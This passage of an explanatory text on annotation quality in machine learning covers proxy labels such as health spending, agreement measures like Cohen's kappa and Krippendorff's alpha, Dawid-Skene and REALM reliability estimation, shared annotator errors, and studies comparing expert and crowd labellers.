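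BERT is now a historical model, and its scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. But the incentive to exploit a writer's habits comes from the data, and the remedy Geva and colleagues proposed, using different writers for the training and test sets, applies to any model. This remedy matters for the commercial projects described earlier, in which a few hundred professionals write both questions and ideal answers.

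Later studies summarised by Beck found related effects among people who labelled text written by others, though they did not repeat this experiment. In 2020 Al Kuwatly and colleagues trained separate models to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, using labels from different groups of annotators. Models trained on native English speakers' labels were more sensitive to attacks than those trained on non-native speakers' labels. Models also differed by annotators' age, but not significantly by gender. In 2022 Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives labelled political arguments differently, and that this difference carried over into the trained models.

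### Health spending in place of illness

Sometimes nobody annotates anything. Developers take a quantity that an organisation already records and use it as y. This is a proxy label, and its systematic error comes from whatever process produced the record. (A chatbot rater's preference between two answers is also a stand-in, for the quality of the answers.)

The best-known case concerns American programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Health systems choose the patients partly with commercial software. By industry estimates, they and other organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for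 outsiders, they also knew the tool's inputs and label.

The tool used a year of insurance records, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected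 patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing the tool against its own label, spending, would have found almost nothing wrong, because it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time away from work, and to patients' dealings with doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Omitting race from the inputs could not solve the problem, because an accurate forecast of spending reproduces the gap.

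The researchers trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label to isolate its effect. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
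| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, to 26.7%. That is a more realistic target than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year that the tool was trying to predict.

Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but their knowledge did little to correct the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

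The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the label to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, but weaker evidence that patients would benefit, because the new label included health and the test also used a measure of health.

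Predicting spending is defensible because the programmes exist partly to save money, and the most expensive patients may offer the largest savings. Spending is also easy to measure, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted it. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, but argue that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some other costs, such as primary care. Avoidable spending would therefore be a better label than total spending, even on financial grounds.

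A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count could understate illness among the patients with the least access to care. The blood tests and blood-pressure readings partly address this problem, though they also require a visit. The hospital's actual goal is to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help, and they may not be the sickest. The researchers acknowledge that health systems assume sicker patients benefit more. Benjamin (2019), in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary on the study, credits the team with building a finer measure of health than the developers had used. The team had to extract and clean more data to build it, which helps explain why developers use spending instead.

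### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

In the spending case, everyone could agree that the tool was supposed to find patients who needed care. A later study of knee arthritis changed the construct being measured. Doctors rate arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren and Lawrence scale, but low-income patients report more pain than others with the same grade (Stanford HAI, 2021). The team that studied this problem included the computer scientist Jure Leskovec, as well as Obermeyer and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan.

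The scale grades visible damage from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations. The team had X-rays, radiologists' grades and pain questionnaires for 4,172 Americans with knee arthritis or at high risk of it. It trained a neural network on 25,049 observations, each pairing one knee's X-ray with the patient's own pain score for that knee, and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients.

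Black patients' pain averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The team asked how much of this gap, and of similar gaps by income and education, would remain among patients with equally severe arthritis, as measured by either the radiologists' grade or the network's score.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at equal radiologists' grade | Gap at equal network score |
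|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's score for 43%. The team concluded that much of the extra pain comes from something inside the knee that the standard grade misses, and not only from outside causes such as stress. In a simulation, using the network's score to decide which knees were severe enough for surgery raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11% to 22%.

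The radiologists were applying a published definition of severity, under which a painful knee with little visible damage is correctly graded as mild, so the results don't show that the network beat them at their own job. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict the grades, and it reproduced them closely (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match). When the network was trained on pain instead, and its scores were sorted into five levels of the same sizes as the grades, they matched the grade only 49% of the time. The X-rays and the type of network were the same, and the main change was in who supplied the labels. The grades depended on which features of a knee the scale's creators had counted as severe disease, whereas the pain labels depended on what patients experienced. Radiologists still had some influence on the pain-trained network, because it also learned to predict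 their grades and 18 other features as a secondary task.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as its main example of a model built to remedy a health disparity. But reported pain is an imperfect measure of what is wrong with a knee. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same national collection of X-rays, starts from the premise that factors both inside and outside the knee affect how patients perceive pain. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between observations, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. That may be enough to study differences between groups, but the score is a poor guide to one person's pain.

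A more serious worry is that the network may have learned something other than anatomy. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) warn that shortcuts, patterns that are easy for a model to detect but medically misleading, make it trivial to build surprisingly accurate models that make no medical sense. According to Dartmouth Health, the hospital system where they work, models for reading knee X-rays relied on differences in equipment and clinical sites, and one model could even learn what year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these clues had little success because the models used others instead. If patients at one clinic report more pain, a network that recognises the clinic's machine can predict pain without learning anything about knees.

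The knee-pain team had anticipated part of this objection. It trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The score still accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. A clue specific to one site's equipment could not explain this result. The score also predicted pain after the team adjusted for race, income and education, so the network had not merely learned to recognise disadvantaged patients.

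That adjustment does not show how much of the 43% came from recognising race, because a score can contain both real signs of disease and clues to group membership. Another of the team's experiments gives a partial answer. A network trained without any Black patients could hardly have learned to link signs of race with pain, yet it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference between the two results could come from painful conditions that are more common in Black patients' knees, or from clues to race. The team could not identify which features the network used, and it did not test whether the additional patients would do better after surgery.

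## Does agreement between annotators show that the labels are right?

Few annotation teams have an independent measure, such as a patient's pain score, to compare their labels with. Most check whether annotators agree with one another, because that requires only a second set of labels. Agreement is good evidence that different people can apply the guidelines in the same way. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because people can make the same mistakes.

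### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators read the same 100 job advertisements and give the same answer on 80 of them. Some of that agreement is luck. If each says yes to half of the advertisements, they would agree on about 50 even if they were tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

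Here κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Chance agreement rises when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each roll a die and answer yes only on a six will agree 72% of the time without reading the items, as Unofficial Google Data Science points out.

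Kappa works for two annotators who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, to items that some of them skipped, and to scores as well as categories. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed figure is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and the expected figure is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. For categories, any mismatch usually counts as 1. For ratings from 1 to 5, a common choice is the squared difference, so labels of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and labels of 1 and 5 as 16. For the 100 advertisements, alpha is also about 0.6.

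Rare categories make both coefficients hard to interpret. Suppose the annotators are looking for something unusual, such as jobs that require diving, and each says yes to 10 advertisements out of 100. They again agree on 80, but they never say yes to the same advertisement. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is −0.11, and alpha is about the same. Statisticians call high raw agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, also reports a kappa of −0.11, for a score on which the raters gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time.

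In the diving example, the low kappa is a fair warning because the annotators did not agree on a single case. In some other datasets, a low kappa means very little. The raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) agreed on 13 of 14 items for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every item the same score and the other does not, so one disagreement was enough to produce this result.

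Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label dominates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to more than a dozen agreement measures, recommends considering class imbalance when choosing one. But AC1 can make agreement look too high. It is 0.76 for the diving advertisements, even though the annotators never agreed on a yes. Reporting agreement on the yes cases separately would be more informative than either coefficient.

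What counts as a good score is also unclear. Many papers call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", following a scale from 1977, but James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds. Scores also depend on the annotators as well as the task. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches under the same guidelines, mostly because different people had labelled them.

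### Why teams still measure it

Agreement is easy to measure, and low agreement often helps a team find problems in its guidelines. If two careful annotators disagree on every advertisement containing "team player", the guidelines probably need a rule for that phrase. A team can discover this in a pilot of fifty advertisements, before it pays for five thousand.

Very low reliability also limits validity. If the scores y are the true values t plus only random error e, reliability is the share of the variation in y that comes from t, and the correlation between y and t is the square root of the reliability. Scores with a reliability of 0.25 therefore can't correlate with the construct at more than 0.5, however well it is defined. At a reliability of 0.81, the limit is 0.9. Systematic error can keep the actual correlation far below the limit, so high reliability doesn't show that the scores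 are valid.

Agreement and correctness do go together on some tasks. For *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two annotators classified how scientific papers misrepresent the work they cite. A machine-learning expert checked samples on which they had agreed and found the labels almost always correct. The check covered at most 64 citations, and for 49 of them one of the annotators had planted the error, so there was a definite answer to find. Agreement is more likely to go with correctness in such cases than on a vaguer question, such as whether a job "requires teamwork".

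### When voting works

If annotators make independent mistakes, a majority vote can be much more accurate than any one of them. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right (30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%). With nine annotators, the figure is 90.1%. Voting lowers accuracy if annotators are usually wrong. If five annotators are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

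Independence matters as much as accuracy. Members of another group might also each be right 70% of the time, but all misread the same 20% of advertisements. On the other 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared misreading of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of five is right | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| Majority of nine is right | 90.1% | 79.8% |
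| Limit with ever more annotators | 100% | 80% |
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 82.5% |
| Kappa, if yes and no are equally common | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The group with the worse majority labels has much higher agreement. A team that followed the usual thresholds would accept that group's labels and reject those of the group with independent mistakes, even though the majority of nine votes from the second group is right 90% of the time. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) also concluded, from a study of annotators who marked word senses, that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good dataset.

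Even partly shared mistakes reduce the value of extra annotators. According to a formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), k judges whose biases have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected on fewer than one item if their errors were independent.

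Voting can also discard a correct answer that only a minority gave. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examines Arabic comments that three people had labelled as sexist or not. The majority label was "not sexist" for 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women, and for 14 of these, one annotator had said "sexist".

### Estimating who is reliable

A vote gives every annotator equal weight, even if some are much better than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed it for medical records, where doctors may record the same patient's history differently. It works as follows for the teamwork labels.

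1. Estimate the true labels from the votes. An advertisement with two yeses out of three starts with a 67% chance of requiring teamwork.
2. Use these estimates to work out each annotator's error rates: how often she says yes to jobs that probably require teamwork, and how often to jobs that probably do not. Also estimate the share of all jobs that require it.
3. Estimate the true labels again, this time taking the error rates into account.
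4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result of step 3 can differ from the majority vote. Suppose the current estimate is that 30% of jobs require teamwork. Ana says yes to 90% of the jobs that require it and 5% of those that do not. Ben and Carla each say yes to 50% of the jobs that require it and 10% of those that do not. For one advertisement, Ana says yes, and Ben and Carla say no. The probability that a job requires teamwork and gets these answers is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0675. The probability that a job does not require teamwork and gets the same answers is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0284. The chance that this job requires teamwork is 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.0284), or about 70%.

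The method also treats experts as fallible. If a hospital assumed that its senior doctor was always right, it would count an error against a junior doctor whenever the junior was right and the senior wrong. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes software for the method and applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health, estimating how accurate each anaesthetist is and what kinds of mistakes each one makes.

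*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a crowd of annotators who missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Two of the annotators were usually wrong. With three labels per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. The advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points in a version without those two annotators, where errors did not depend on the true label.

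The method assumes that each item has one true label and that, given this label, annotators make their mistakes independently. When people legitimately disagree, for instance about whether a chatbot's reply is safe, the method treats the minority as incompetent, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports. It also needs several labels for each item, which many projects can't afford.

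Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid that last requirement by estimating annotators' reliability while they train the model. REALM gives annotator i an expertise score βᵢ between 0 and 1, and assumes that the probability of her choosing label y is

βᵢ f(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

where f(y) is the model's own probability for that label and K is the number of possible labels. A score of 1 means that the model should learn to reproduce her labels. A score of 0 means that she is guessing, so it should learn nothing from them. During training, the scores rise for annotators whose labels fit the patterns that the model is learning from the text. This works even with one label per item, because the model's prediction takes the place of a second annotator.

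Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with real crowd labels. The table shows a 250-million-parameter model's accuracy against gold labels after training on several labels per item.

| Task | All labels, equal weight | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxicity on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
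| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions on Reddit | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

With only one label per comment, REALM still reached 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. The test favored REALM because the researchers built each training pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the gold labels, and an ordinary crowd would have fewer people at those extremes. On the Reddit comments, where trained raters were all about equally good, no method had a clear advantage. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the method's benefit for a large model that has already learned more about the task is uncertain.

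The expertise scores can be badly wrong on questions with two possible answers. In a simulation with one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, REALM gave the good annotator a score between 0.84 and 0.98 on the four datasets with three or more options. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks and has two options, it gave the same annotator 0.28, so a firm that dismissed everyone scoring below 0.5 would lose its best annotator. With only two options, an unsure model's prediction is close to a coin toss, so a reliable annotator paired with an unsure model fits the labels almost as well as a poor annotator paired with a confident model.

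The model's accuracy on PIQA still rose, from 46% to 66%, because the other two annotators scored zero and so had even less influence. But that gain overstates how well the method works, because someone who is right 10% of the time on two-option questions is usually wrong, and ordinary training on such labels teaches a model to give wrong answers. The largest model scored 26% after ordinary training, while random guessing would score 50%.

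### Mistakes that everyone shares

Dawid and Skene's method can fail when bad annotators outnumber a good one. Ghiasvand and colleagues again simulated one good annotator and two bad ones, this time on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options. A model trained on Dawid and Skene's estimates scored 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the method treated the bad majority's answers as correct. REALM reached 57% because it could also use the text of the questions.

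Using the text doesn't help when the text itself causes the mistake. In the earlier example, annotators say yes to any advertisement with the phrase "team player". Five of them give identical labels, so Dawid and Skene's method estimates that none of them makes mistakes. REALM would probably give them high scores too, because a model can easily predict their labels from the text. It might well give a low score to a sixth annotator who judged the jobs correctly.

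Better statistics can't solve this problem using only the advertisements and the labels. The annotators would produce the same labels whether the phrase was a perfect guide to which jobs require teamwork or misled them about 300 jobs in 1,000, so any calculation from that data would give the same answer in both cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, observe that methods which estimate accuracy from agreement count shared errors as correct answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, judges' scores and disagreements cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

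The SummEval dataset (Fabbri, Kryściński et al., 2020) contains reliable labels that cannot all be valid. Three experts and five crowdworkers, given the same instructions, rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. After the first round, agreement (alpha) was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts, so a team that chose by agreement would have kept the crowdworkers. But the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

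Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed the ratings. For coherence, the crowd's average had a reliability of 0.83 and the experts' 0.79. If both groups had measured the same thing, their averages should have correlated at about √(0.83 × 0.79) = 0.81. The actual correlation was 0.04. The experts' ratings differed considerably between the sixteen computer systems that had written the summaries. The crowdworkers' ratings differed between news articles but hardly at all between systems, which made them useless for comparing the systems.

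At least one group was reliably measuring something other than what the instructions asked for, and nobody could have discovered this from either group's agreement alone. This doesn't prove that the experts were right. The experts also saw each other's scores before a second round of rating, which raised their agreement, so the groups differed in more than expertise.

### Finding the cause and testing validity

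The outside evidence a team needs depends on what has gone wrong. Harvey and colleagues used their ten interviews and 132 publications on annotation quality to match each of the five sources of trouble with remedies.

| Source of trouble | Remedy | In the teamwork project |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Retrain annotators, give them feedback, or remove some | Show the annotator who skims what she missed |
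| Ambiguity | Improve the instructions or categories | Add a rule for "team player" |
| Impossibility | Process the data again, or remove items | Restore lost headings; drop the one-line driver's advertisement |
| Subjectivity | Improve the instructions or categories | Say how much cooperation amounts to a requirement |
| Identity | Remove annotators from outside the intended group | Use people who hire nurses |

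A team cannot tell from low agreement alone which row applies. Harvey and colleagues suggest having the same people label some items again later. An annotator who gives the same answer both times, but a different one from her colleague, probably holds a settled view. One who changes her answer may be guessing because the instructions are unclear, or she may have been careless. Nobody has established how long to wait between the two rounds. Offering the answer "cannot tell from the advertisement" helps separate missing information from unclear instructions.

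Choosing the wrong remedy for disagreement can be unfair to annotators as well as useless. A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Harvey and colleagues cite, found that managers often treated all low-agreement labels as annotators' errors, rejected large amounts of work and refused to pay for it. If the instructions are ambiguous, the annotators who redo the work will disagree too.

Annotators from the wrong group are especially hard to detect through agreement, because they may agree with each other very well. The same goes for a clear rule that misses part of the concept. For these problems Harvey and colleagues recommend tests of validity, several of which a small team could afford:

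- Face validity: read a sample and see whether the labels look right. Eight of the ten interviewees did this, but informally and without publishing the results. Writing them down would cost little.
- Content validity: before labelling starts, ask people who know the theory to rate each category for clarity and for how well it fits the definition. One interviewee's team did this.
- Convergent validity: compare the labels with another team's. This is often impossible because that team left out its definitions. In one review of datasets about negation, a third had no guidelines at all.
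- Discriminant validity: check whether the labels predict something they should not, such as which annotator produced them. None of the interviewees reported doing this.
- Predictive validity: name in advance what the labels ought to predict. Otherwise a team may settle for whatever works, like the practitioners in one study who collected labels of people's emotions from moment to moment, then judged them by whether they predicted that someone was "generally sad".

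The interviewees were all researchers in North America, and Harvey and colleagues did not test whether teams that follow this advice produce better labels. Some interviewees already knew that high agreement did not make their labels correct, but felt they had to report it for others to accept the work. Better advice will not change this pressure unless reviewers also start asking for evidence of validity.

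Another test compares ordinary annotators with a group of experts who label the same items. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a version called cross-replication reliability, which divides the agreement between the groups by the square root of the product of the agreement within each group. The division keeps random error from making the groups look more different than they are. A team can do this on a few hundred items and leave the rest to cheaper annotators. The test relies on the experts' labels, though, and experts can be unsure too. If they can't agree whether a photograph of a Lego figure with a Lego guitar shows a guitar, the team needs a clearer definition before it can judge other annotators against them.

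## When do experts label better than other people?

Checking untrained people's labels against experts' labels makes sense only if the experts are right more often. A few untrained people together can match a specialist on some tasks, but on others adding more people doesn't help because they all make the same mistake. Several studies have compared the two groups on the same items, but nearly all had to use some experts' labels as the standard, which limits what they can show about the experts' own accuracy.

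### Four workers for one expert

The best-known evidence for non-experts comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that already had trusted labels. Ten workers labelled each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

| Task | Items | Ten workers, pooled | Point of comparison |
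|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | Correlation of 0.67 with experts' average | One expert: 0.58 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | Correlation of 0.952 with published scores | An earlier study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% match the gold label | Experts agree on 91% to 96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 94% match | None for this version of the task |
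| Choose the meaning of "president" | 177 | 99.4% match | Best program of the time: 98% |

The often-cited claim that four non-experts equal one expert comes only from Snow and colleagues' data on headlines. Six experts had scored each headline from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Snow and colleagues compared each expert with the average of the other five and found a typical correlation of 0.576. The correlation was 0.417 for a single non-expert and 0.589 for the average of four. Matching an expert took two non-experts for anger, disgust and sadness and nine for surprise, while ten fell slightly short for fear.

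Much of this gain is arithmetic. If one worker's ratings correlate with the experts' average at r₁, and any two workers' ratings correlate with each other at ρ, then the average of n workers should correlate with the experts' average at

r₁ × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

The results for one worker and for ten imply that ρ is about 0.32. The formula then predicts 0.595 for four workers, very close to the actual figure, and a ceiling of about 0.74 for an unlimited number. The workers were noisy, but most of the noise was specific to each worker and cancelled out when their labels were averaged. Averaging four experts would have raised the experts' score too, so the comparison of four workers with one expert is about price. The individual expert still did better than the individual worker.

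Snow and colleagues chose tasks that non-experts could learn easily, and everything a worker needed was in the text. The gold labels they compared workers with also came from earlier annotators, about whom the paper gives little information. Díaz and Smith use it as an example of a study that treats gold labels as "expert" without specifying who made them. Measuring how often workers agree with experts cannot normally show that the experts were wrong, but in one case nine of ten workers rejected a gold label that was a mistake. An annotator had marked "president" as meaning the head of a company in a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya.

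The researchers also trained a simple word-counting program to predict the emotions in headlines. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.135 with the experts' ratings when it was trained on one worker rating per headline, and 0.116 when it was trained on a single expert's ratings. Both results are poor and the program is long obsolete, but the researchers' explanation for the difference still matters. They suggested that a single set of worker ratings mixed several people's habits, so no one person's bias dominated the training data.

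### Mistakes that only professionals notice

Translation gave a very different result. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) combined translations from a 2020 machine translation competition with some by humans. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same sentences on the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The English-to-German set had 1,418 segments, each roughly a sentence, with ten translations of each.

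| Source of the German translation | Crowdworkers' score | Professionals' score |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translator A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human translation, heavily reworded | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The gap between the best human and machine translations was 0.20 points in the crowdworkers' ratings and 1.21 points in the professionals'. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, and placed the system the crowdworkers had ranked first seventh.

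Three professionals but only one crowdworker rated each segment, which made the comparison slightly unequal, but random error can't explain the result. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the average over 1,418 segments would be off by only about 0.03. An error of that size could swap a few adjacent places in the crowd's ranking, but it couldn't shrink a gap of 1.21 points to 0.20. The crowdworkers seem to have made the same kind of mistake. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers preferred literal translations, which are easy to check word by word, and marked down the reworded version for departing from the original.

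The professionals' scores might also be biased by their taste in style. To check the scores, the researchers had six other professionals mark and classify every error, with 5 penalty points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. The two groups ranked the systems in much the same order. For German, machine translations received 4.3 times as many penalty points for mistranslation as human translations did. Anyone who reads both languages can check whether a translation changes a sentence's meaning, so this difference is hard to attribute to taste.

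The professionals differed widely in strictness. On the Chinese texts, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, a larger difference than the one between the human translations and the best machine translations. If each professional had rated a different system, the ranking would have depended heavily on who rated which system. The researchers avoided this by having each rater judge all ten versions of a document. Collecting enough professional ratings is also expensive. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

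These translation systems are now outdated, so we can't infer today's gap between humans and machines from the gap in 2020. But the reason the crowd failed still applies. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowdworkers as judges had used older and weaker systems. Almost anybody can spot a garbled sentence, but it takes someone who understands both languages well to spot a fluent sentence that reverses the meaning of the original. Annotators who were good enough for one generation of systems may therefore not be good enough for the next.

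### Knowledge of a place

Other kinds of expertise don't come with formal qualifications. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) compared how crowdworkers and feminist and anti-racism activists labelled hate speech on Twitter. The crowdworkers applied the label more often. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, though perhaps only because those labels were more consistent.

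A Chicago study found a difference in the opposite direction. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) studied 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users, mostly young people with ties to gangs, because they wanted to train a system to detect aggression and grief. A local violence-prevention organisation found them two experts, a resident in his early twenties and an outreach worker in her late twenties. The other two annotators were graduate students of social work. The students received an overview of local gangs and their rivalries, followed twenty of the users for a week, and got feedback on 100 practice posts.

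| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled by the students (combined) | 6.7% | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| Posts labelled by the community experts (combined) | 23.6% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| Correlation between the two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the groups | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Training seems to have been enough for the students to label loss as the experts did, since they agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other. For aggression, the two groups disagreed on 19% of posts, and in about 95% of those cases the experts had labeled the post as aggression and the students had not.

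Hand gestures explain many of these cases. They appeared in 572 posts, and the groups disagreed about aggression in roughly 42% of them. In interviews, the experts said that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows membership, while "throwing down" the sign shows contempt for that gang. They also recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. The students recognised none of this, and they did not disagree with each other any more often when a post contained a gesture. They disagreed with each other about aggression on only 5.7% of all posts, against 13.4% for the experts, because both students rarely labelled a post aggressive. A project manager who looked only at raw agreement would have preferred the students. Patton and colleagues add that hiring more non-experts would probably not have revealed what the gestures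 meant.

The experts' figure of 23.6% is not necessarily correct. The researchers gave them no definition of aggression, because they wanted to learn the community's own, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as aggression rather than the facts. The labels for substance use seem to reflect a similar disagreement. When a photograph showed a joint and the groups disagreed, the students were nearly always the ones who chose "substance use". The experts surely knew what a joint was, but presumably thought that its presence did not make the post about drugs. The researchers also suggest that the experts may have leaned towards "aggression" because a missed threat could get somebody they knew killed, and that the students may have leaned away from it for fear of reinforcing a stereotype. The researchers had no outside record, such as whether violence followed a post, to check the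 labels against.

The case shows the danger of treating an unusual label as a mistake. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes statistical bias from prejudice. An annotator whose answers are far from the group's average is statistically biased, but she may belong to the community in question and know more than the others, in which case the average reflects the prejudice. For example, nine students who misread a hand gesture would outvote the one Chicago outreach worker who understood it.

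### When specialists miss things

Medicine is a harder test of experts because the people being checked are already highly trained. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale, partly by looking for tiny bulges in the blood vessels called microaneurysms. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until all three agreed. The researchers used these agreed grades as the standard.

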